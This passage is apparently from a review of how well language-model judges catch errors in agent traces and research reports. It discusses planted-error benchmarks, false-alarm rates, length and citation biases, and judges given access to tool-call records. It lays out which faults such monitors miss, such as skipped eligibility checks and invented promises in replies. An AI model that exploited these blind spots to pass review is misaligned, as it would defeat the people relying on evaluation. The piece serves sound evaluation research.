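Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning cases. It is much more likely to have given both versions equal marks in nearly all of them than to have preferred the damaged version every time. The published accuracies do not distinguish ties from preferences for the damaged version, so the top scores are ambiguous too. A judge that passes 45.7% of cases is reliable whenever its scores differ if it ties on the rest, but it is worse than choosing at random if it prefers the damaged version in the rest.

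A tie isn't always a mistake. For example, one edit changed "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations. A judge could detect this error and still reasonably give the report the same mark. The pass rate therefore combines errors the judge missed with errors it treated as too small to affect the mark.

Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole text. The table shows the results with a rubric.

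| Judge | Reasoning, whole trace | Reasoning, single step | Report, whole | Report, single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

The gains range from 6 to 31 percentage points, but they probably overstate what an evaluator would achieve in practice. For reasoning, the judge receives the earlier steps and the step that the researchers edited, so it doesn't have to find the error. An evaluator with an ordinary trace wouldn't know which step to show the judge and would have to score them all. Judging the whole text also worked better for errors that depend on context, such as a report that drifts from the question.

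Developers sometimes use a judge to choose the best of several runs. Accuracy fell when the original had to outscore four to seven damaged versions at once, especially for traces. Some decline is inevitable, since one tie or wrong preference fails the whole group.

### High agreement and missed errors

These results can be consistent with SeekBench, where GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa = 0.73). Sorting ordinary steps into categories is a different task from noticing one subtle error. Most steps are easy to label. For example, a judge can easily spot a repeated query by comparing it with the previous one. A judge can therefore agree with people on most steps and still miss nearly all the hard cases.

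Suppose people label 1,000 steps and find 300 grounded and 700 ungrounded. A judge agrees with them on all but 20 steps. Each of these 20 has a single wrong name or date that makes it ungrounded, and the judge calls them all grounded. The two agree on 98% of the steps. By chance they would agree on 0.3 · 0.32 + 0.7 · 0.68 = 57.2%, so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.95

The judge reached almost perfect agreement but missed all 20 subtle errors, so it would score zero on a test made up only of such errors.

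The judges also had different tasks. In SeekBench, the judge answers narrow questions about one part of a trace. In REFLECT's whole-trace test, it has to find the error among many steps and then lower a general mark because of it. Good agreement on labels supports a judge's estimate of how often an agent's steps are grounded much more strongly than it supports the judge's verdict on a single step.

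### Invalid steps and missing steps

Mittal and Arike (2026) also planted errors in their March benchmark, *C2-Faith*, but they measured false alarms as well. They call reasoning faithful if each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. This definition covers validity and completeness but not causal faithfulness, so a judge could do well on their test without being able to tell whether the reasoning produced the answer.

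The study used 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version. In the first experiment, the judge saw one step and the steps before it. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step, if there was one.

| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Bad solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
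|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it also flagged almost 30% of the sound ones. Subtracting the false alarms moves it from first place to last, with 65 points against 82 for o4-mini. All three judges were much less reliable on whole solutions. Even o4-mini, the best of them, flagged 40% of the sound solutions and correctly identified the faulty step in only 68% of the bad ones.

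Checking each step separately would not solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step and independent errors, a judge would flag at least one step in 76% of sound 13-step solutions (1 − 0.896¹³). Thirteen steps is the median length in this set. An evaluator who judges traces step by step should therefore report how many sound traces receive at least one flag.

To test completeness, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of these steps gone, the average rating was about 3. Mittal and Arike conclude that judges mistake a smooth text for a complete one. This is plausible, but the reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps and was also one of the three judges. Some deleted steps may have been easy for a reader to fill in, and ratings from people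 would have been a better reference.

Mathematics also differs from research with documents, because a judge can often check a line of algebra from the lines above it but needs document 2 to check whether Ana Ruiz was born in Corvane. The error rates may therefore be quite different for retrieval-augmented agents.

### What human preferences can validate

Most developers of benchmarks for deep research agents test the judge by asking people which of two reports is better and checking whether the judge agrees, rather than by planting errors. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, March 2026) examined this practice using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for reports on computer science. Its judge measures how much of the expected content a report covers, how relevant its paragraphs are, and the precision and recall of its citations. Five experts ranked reports from six systems,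 which gave 600 pairs with two expert verdicts each.

Two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, and the judge's overall score matched the experts' verdicts on 51.6%. These figures look low partly because ties were allowed, and it counted as disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. If such cases get half credit, agreement between the experts rises to 82.9%.

Hwang and colleagues also compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The τ between the judge's and the experts' rankings was 0.40 for systems but only 0.25 for single answers. The figure for systems rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out Elicit, whose reports the experts liked less than the judge did. The researchers had changed the format of all the reports, which may have made Elicit's worse. Still, dropping the system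 with the most disagreement is bound to improve the result, and the 0.70 is based on only the ten pairs formed by the remaining five systems.

Systems are easier to rank than individual answers because random errors average out. Suppose system A is better than system B on every question, and the judge picks A 60% of the time. The judge is wrong 40% of the time on any one question, but A wins a majority of 100 questions with probability of about 97%. This works only if the judge's errors are independent. If B's reports are longer and the judge favors longer reports, adding questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

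Overall preferences are also a poor test of individual measures, because people can prefer a report for many reasons. In a smaller study, the judge's score for content coverage matched the experts' overall preferences on 25% of pairs. When the experts rated coverage itself, agreement rose to 58%. When experts and the judge assessed citations for the same claims, agreement was 69% on recall and 75% on precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to validate rankings of systems. People validating a specific measure should answer the same question as the judge.

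They also conclude that judges resemble researchers from a neighbouring field more than specialists. The judge matched the experts on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near the experts' field, and on 57.3% when the experts had written questions about topics they knew intimately. But these figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference is smaller than its standard error (about 8 points), and the two sets of questions also differed. The concern is still reasonable, and *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, also warns that judges may miss errors that only a specialist would recognize.

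### Length, citations and wording

Systematic preferences are a bigger problem than random errors because they don't average out. Hou and colleagues looked for them by giving four open-weight judges (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic) pairs of scientific answers that people had already compared. The people could consult the cited papers, but the judges saw only the answers.

On SciArena, all four judges favoured answers that spread their citations over more sources, and did so more strongly than people. When an answer's lead in source diversity was one standard deviation larger, its chance of winning was 5.2 to 7.5 points higher with the judges and 1.8 points higher with people. The judges differed on the number of citations. For the same increase in an answer's lead in citation count, its chance of winning was 12.8 points lower with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points lower with Llama,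 while the other two judges showed no clear preference. An agent that cites heavily could therefore rank high or low depending on the judge.

As judges, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers on SciArena, where people had no clear preference about length. On the smaller ResearchQA set, however, people favoured longer answers even more than the judges did. The judges did not penalize mismatched reference numbers as people did.

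Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists on ResearchQA, but not the answers. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although this would probably cause the most trouble for a reader checking a source. Incorrect past years also lowered it more than future years did, even though a future publication date is plainly impossible. The judges respond to how references look, but these results give little reason to think the judges assess whether a reference is valid.

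Wording can matter too: a January 2026 study found that judges' verdicts shifted when only the wording of an agent's reasoning changed.

### Letting the judge see what the agent saw

One remedy is to give the judge the agent's tool calls and their results, so that it can check claims against them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated customer-service desk, using 100 clean runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. In 200 of the copies, the fault leaves the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.

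A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It seemed to detect many of them, but it could not have detected any, because the clean runs had exactly the same requests and replies. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flags on clean runs, much as Khan and Bhuyan did for moved citations:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

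The judge that saw only the reply had a discrimination of zero. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its discrimination was 0.69, so most of the improvement came from seeing the steps and the rest from the instructions.

Access to the record was not enough for every judge. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The larger judge flagged one of these promises every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases. It checked the agent's steps well but hardly compared the reply with them. An evaluator could split the reply into separate claims and have the judge look for each one in the record, as citation-checking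 pipelines already do.

An ordinary program can do part of this work. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four of the six types, with no false alarms, but missed every fault of the other two. The larger judge caught all the faults of one of those two types, use of the wrong tool. Together, the checker and the larger judge would have missed only invented promises. The models were small and the task was simple and scripted, though, and a research trace with dozens of web pages would be harder to check.

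### Planted errors and expert samples

Evaluators can also test a judge on their own agent's traces before relying on it. They can plant known errors in a sample of traces, keep the originals as controls, and report results for each type of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies this design to medical agents, pairing correct runs with copies that contain one clinical error. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses controlled deletions to check its completeness scores for research reports.

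Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the ones agents make themselves, so experts should also review a sample of real verdicts. The sample needs to include outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that reviewers can find errors the judge missed. It also has to be large if the errors are rare. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

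In *RubricAtlas*, the first author audited a sample of the judge's decisions. This is useful, but an audit by an outside specialist would provide stronger evidence. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the judge's. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, those working near their field deferred to the judge more often than those working on their own specialty.
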